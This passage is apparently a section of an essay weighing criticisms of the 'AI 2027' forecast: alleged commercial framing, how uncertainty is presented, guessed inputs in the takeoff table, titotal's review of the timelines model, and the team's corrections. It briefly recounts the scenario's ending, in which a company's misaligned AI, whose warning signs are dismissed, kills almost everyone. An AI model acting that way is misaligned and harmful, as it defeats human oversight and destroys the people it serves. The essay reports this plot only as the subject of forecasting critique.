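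The blogger se gyges suspects that the story serves a different interest and reads it mainly as a variation on OpenAI's business plan. Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety, but se gyges thinks he kept most of its assumptions, such as the overriding importance of computing power and the value of high test scores. In the story, one American company, OpenBrain, leaves all its domestic rivals behind. In the slowdown ending, it benefits greatly when the government effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells it most of their computing power.

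S.K., the commenter who debated se gyges on LessWrong, replied that the plot would work equally well with another company in OpenBrain's place. The authors told Roose they had made OpenBrain a composite of the leading American labs. S.K. also pointed out that they discuss the danger of a company seizing power in two expandable sections. But se gyges thought this was far too little, and that the possibility that a company is trying to take over the world should not be in a section readers have to click to open.

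The rest of the plot makes deliberate promotion unlikely. In the ending that the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain at first dismisses signs that its AI is misaligned, someone quits and leaks them to *The New York Times*, and the company's AI eventually kills almost everyone. But a frightening story can benefit a company even if nobody intended it to. Investors who believe that one firm may soon own the most powerful technology ever built have a reason to buy its shares, even if the technology is dangerous.

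Hogan, Laser and Ongweso (2026), in *Predictions Volume I*, a collection of academic essays, use Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds the hype it is supposed to oppose. The term fits se gyges's worry well. If *AI 2027* has fed hype, that is a reason to regret the story, but not evidence that its authors adjusted their forecast to help anyone.

#### Published dates and private ones

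The authors' dates are easier to test than their plot. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already a year later than the story's date. He recalled in a comment under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that the footnote about later medians didn't give his own.

According to The Star, Kokotajlo told Roose before the release that "we predict" fully autonomous AIs that are better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". His own median doesn't support so strong a claim. He has since said that he also told Roose that his median was later and explained the difference between a median and a mode, but the article includes neither point. A journalist may have cut the qualification, but readers of a major newspaper still got a date that the lead author thought less likely than not, and the early date suited a warning.

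The later revisions are evidence against the charge of advocacy. After publication, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median forecasts to later dates and said so publicly, even though newspapers treated the change as a retreat. Someone who mainly wanted to alarm people would have had good reason to keep quiet. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions as evidence came in, which is hard to explain if they are propaganda.

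But these revisions mostly change the dates. They do little to address Huang's objection to the plot, because the team can keep revising the timeline without reconsidering whether companies, governments and AIs would behave as they do in the story.

### Mixed signals

Huang objected to the presentation mainly because she couldn't tell how seriously to take it. The authors emphasise their forecasting records and the research behind the story, which suggests that readers should spend time evaluating the claims. But they also say that they aren't attached to this particular scenario and that many things could happen, and she thought they should choose between the two positions. It was also hard to find which research supported which event, so a sceptical reader had nowhere to start checking the claims.

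One of the research supplements has a chart with a line showing the expected path and a warning that the error bars are very large, but the error bars aren't always drawn. Huang and her interviewer joked that they would fill the whole chart. Huang asked why, in that case, you would draw this line and not a completely different one. Readers remember the line, and the warning comes too late to change that. She called this a "sleight of hand".

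Part of this objection is too strong. A forecaster can have a best guess and still be very unsure of it, as when a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. *AI 2027* could reasonably ask readers to take its scenario seriously without expecting it to come true. But a weather forecaster states the uncertainty together with the forecast. The opening text on *AI 2027*'s front page told readers that trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes had informed the story. Readers had to open expandable boxes to find most of the reasons for doubt, including the admission that the authors had set themselves "an impossible task" and the warnings that uncertainty grows after 2026.

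The interviewer also expected that if something predicted for November 2025 failed to happen, the authors would explain it away by saying that the general trend was still right. This was partly correct. The team did grade its own predictions, but it used the result to delay the story's later events without asking whether they would happen at all.

Other critics thought the research was poor. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Roose that the forecast didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence", though Roose doesn't report his detailed reasons. Hogan and colleagues make a broader argument about prediction, mainly with technology companies in mind. They call prediction "a feeling made into an infrastructure that legitimises itself as a scientific quest", and urge people to ask whose interests a prediction serves. This is a sensible question,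 but it applies to every forecast, so it can't show that *AI 2027* is less rigorous than it looks, which required someone to examine the supplements.

### Guesses inside the calculations

Lunt followed one number in the takeoff supplement back to its source. The number is the time it takes to go from a superhuman coder to an AI that outdoes humans at all AI research. The authors first estimated how long this would take if humans did the work without such AIs, using four possibilities:

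| Possibility | Chance | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or nearly | 15% | 0 |
| Training the missing skills takes no more computing power than training the coder did | 25% | 2 |
| Training them takes more computing power | 30% | 5 |
| Closing the gap is a scientific problem, not an engineering one | 30% | 5 |

These average 3.5 years. The supplement assumes that AI speeds up research fivefold at the start of this stage and 25-fold by the end, which shortens the 3.5 years to about 0.3.

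Lunt did not object to this kind of calculation, but he asked where the percentages and the years came from. For one of the five-year figures, he found a guess that the problem would take years rather than decades, with a reference to past progress in game-playing AI. He thought the figure could as easily have been one month or a thousand years. If both five-year figures were fifty years, the average would be 30.5 years, and the same speed-up would reduce it to about 2.7. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2030 instead of December 2027.

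Lunt accepted guesswork when nothing better is available, but he objected to presenting it in 193 pages of statistics, which lead people to expect evidence. He compared this to someone who claims to be "highly uncertain" about when he will die but names a Thursday in January 2073 and the exact second. He suggested that the front page should have said that the authors used mathematics to combine their "arbitrary intuitions". He admitted that he hadn't read all 193 pages, and his description fits some of them better than others. He considered the forecast of computing power basically reasonable.

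A co-author who replied to Lunt agreed that the takeoff forecast was guesswork, and thought the summaries of both the takeoff and timelines supplements should have been clearer about this. The co-author objected mainly to the word "arbitrary", because the team had thought about these questions for longer than almost anyone else and had a forecasting record. The distinction is fair, since an experienced doctor's guess about a patient is worth more than a stranger's. But experience is less reassuring when nobody has seen a similar case before, and nobody has yet seen AI advance from a superhuman coder to something more capable.

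Lunt answered that more disclaimers wouldn't help because the document's academic, precise appearance contradicts them. He also quoted an earlier remark in which the co-author hesitated to add disclaimers for fear that they would convince too many people outside the team's intellectual circle that the work was useless. This remark is among the strongest evidence for the claim about presentation because it shows an author judging a caveat by how it would affect readers' opinions. The co-author sincerely believed the forecasts were informative and didn't want people to trust them too little, but readers need to know that a forecast is a guess to decide for themselves how much to trust it.

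### titotal and the timelines model

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, studied the timelines model more closely than any other critic discussed here, reading the code as well as the description. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks that an AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they take humans. In spring 2025, the best AI had a time horizon of about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.

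In one version of the model, the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. These times form a geometric series, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite by then, wherever it starts.

As titotal pointed out, this makes the forecast surprisingly insensitive to how good AI is today. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Getting there from 15 minutes takes 13 doublings, or about 34 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, would delay the superhuman coder by only seven months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the delay would be almost four years. These figures exclude the further speed-up in the model once AI begins to help with research.

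Lifland and Kokotajlo defend the curve in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argue that an infinite horizon is less absurd than it sounds, because the measure compares AIs with people. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and AIs can reach that point in a finite time only if the doublings speed up. They now think they should have given such curves more weight than the original 45%. Their argument that growth will speed up eventually is reasonable, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time or that the acceleration has already begun, and the forecast date depends on both.

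To show how little the data constrains the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other was still at a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit in on their own blog. A model whose answer depends this much on the choice of curve mostly reflects its authors' prior beliefs. People who already expected an intelligence explosion soon could use it to make their views more precise, but it gave others little reason to change their minds.

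titotal concluded that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. AI Futures Project answered that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Someone who goes to law school without thinking about AI is in effect assuming that AGI won't come soon. If the alternative is intuition alone, Lifland and Kokotajlo think that intuition combined with a flawed model is better.

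This answer is a good defence of building a model for private use, but a weaker defence of publishing one beside a dramatic story, because most readers will see the charts without learning how much the results depend on the choice of curve.

One chart on the website showed a smooth curve running through past AI models and reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027. titotal found that the timelines model hadn't produced it. Lifland had meant to replace this simplified curve with a real output of the model but ran out of time, and the team later found a bug in the curve. Kokotajlo and Alexander had publicly cited new AI results that fell near the curve as support for the forecast.

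The team apologised, but said the mistake had made its case look weaker. The curve showed longer horizons for 2025 than the model's central path did, so the new results would have looked even more impressive next to the model's actual output. If that is right, the chart is evidence against deliberate exaggeration. It still supports the claim about presentation, because people could easily mistake an illustration for a calculated result.

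### How the team treated its critics

The authors had offered money for criticism from the start, and they paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. One bug that titotal found had made the model's date for a superhuman coder nine months too early. After all the corrections, including a few of the team's own, this version's median date using Lifland's estimates moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

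That is a large change for a model that readers had taken as support for the story's date. But the corrected median is close to 2030, the personal estimate Lifland gave in April 2025. He had published a less alarming estimate than his own model's, which someone writing propaganda would be unlikely to do.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi thanked titotal and remarked that the way to get criticism this thoughtful is to post a wrong answer at length and then improve it. Lifland was less happy with the critique, telling AXRP that it was too dismissive of this kind of work, though he accepted some of its technical points.

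The team also added a disclaimer to the timelines forecast, saying it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". In doing so, the team conceded much of what Lunt and titotal had said about presentation. The team maintains that it never claimed the certainty of physics, which is true, but it accepts that it could have been clearer with people who don't follow AI forecasting. Those people made up much of the audience, and many of them had visited before the corrections.

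Inviting criticism is good evidence that the team is sincere, since an organisation that only wanted to persuade people would have little reason to publish its code and pay strangers to find mistakes in it. It is weaker evidence that the forecast is accurate, because the team decides which errors deserve a payment, and critics can fix a bug more easily than an assumption about how governments behave.

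### Whether policy views discredit a forecast

A forecaster's policy views should change how much weight readers give to the bare announcement of a forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive soon. A neutral expert would announce that AGI is coming soon in 80% of cases where it is, and in 20% of cases where it isn't. Hearing the announcement should raise the reader's estimate to 63%. A committed advocate might make the same announcement in 95% of cases where it is and 80% where it isn't, so the reader's estimate should rise only to 34%.

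An author's advocacy is a reason to discount only the claims that readers take on trust. Anyone can check the sum of a geometric series or compare a predicted test score with the real one, regardless of the author's views on treaties. titotal's critique would be just as good if titotal wanted to ban AI, and the team's forecasts for 2025 would have been just as accurate if the team had no views on policy. Excluding everyone with policy views would also exclude many of the people who know most about the subject, including those at AI companies, who have their own reasons to predict rapid progress.

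The authors' views matter most in the parts of *AI 2027* that are hardest for readers to check, namely the motives of the AIs and the decisions of governments. These parts also make the story a warning.

Authors could answer much of the charge by stating their policy aims, previous advocacy and investments on the first page. AI Futures Project discloses a good deal of this on its website, including that Jonas Vollmer, its chief operating officer, helps to manage an AI venture fund, but readers have to visit a separate page to find it.

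Authors can guard against anchoring by recording their probabilities before they write. Publishing those figures with the finished story would also help to show that the authors' aims hadn't shaped the forecast. Readers could compare each author's median with the story's date and see the probabilities for the main turning points, such as whether the AIs are misaligned.

To make the presentation clearer, authors could label each important number as a measurement, a model output or a guess. Readers would then see that the five years in the takeoff table are a guess, even though the multiplication that follows is exact. Lunt might still say that the academic appearance would influence readers more than the labels. He could be right about readers who never look past the story, but labels beside the numbers would at least be harder to miss than a disclaimer in a supplement.

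The authors could also say in advance what would make them abandon the plot instead of postponing it. For example, they might name a year by which AI should be doing most AI research, or a level of US-China cooperation that the story rules out. Without such a limit, they can't easily answer critics who suspect them of protecting a conclusion.
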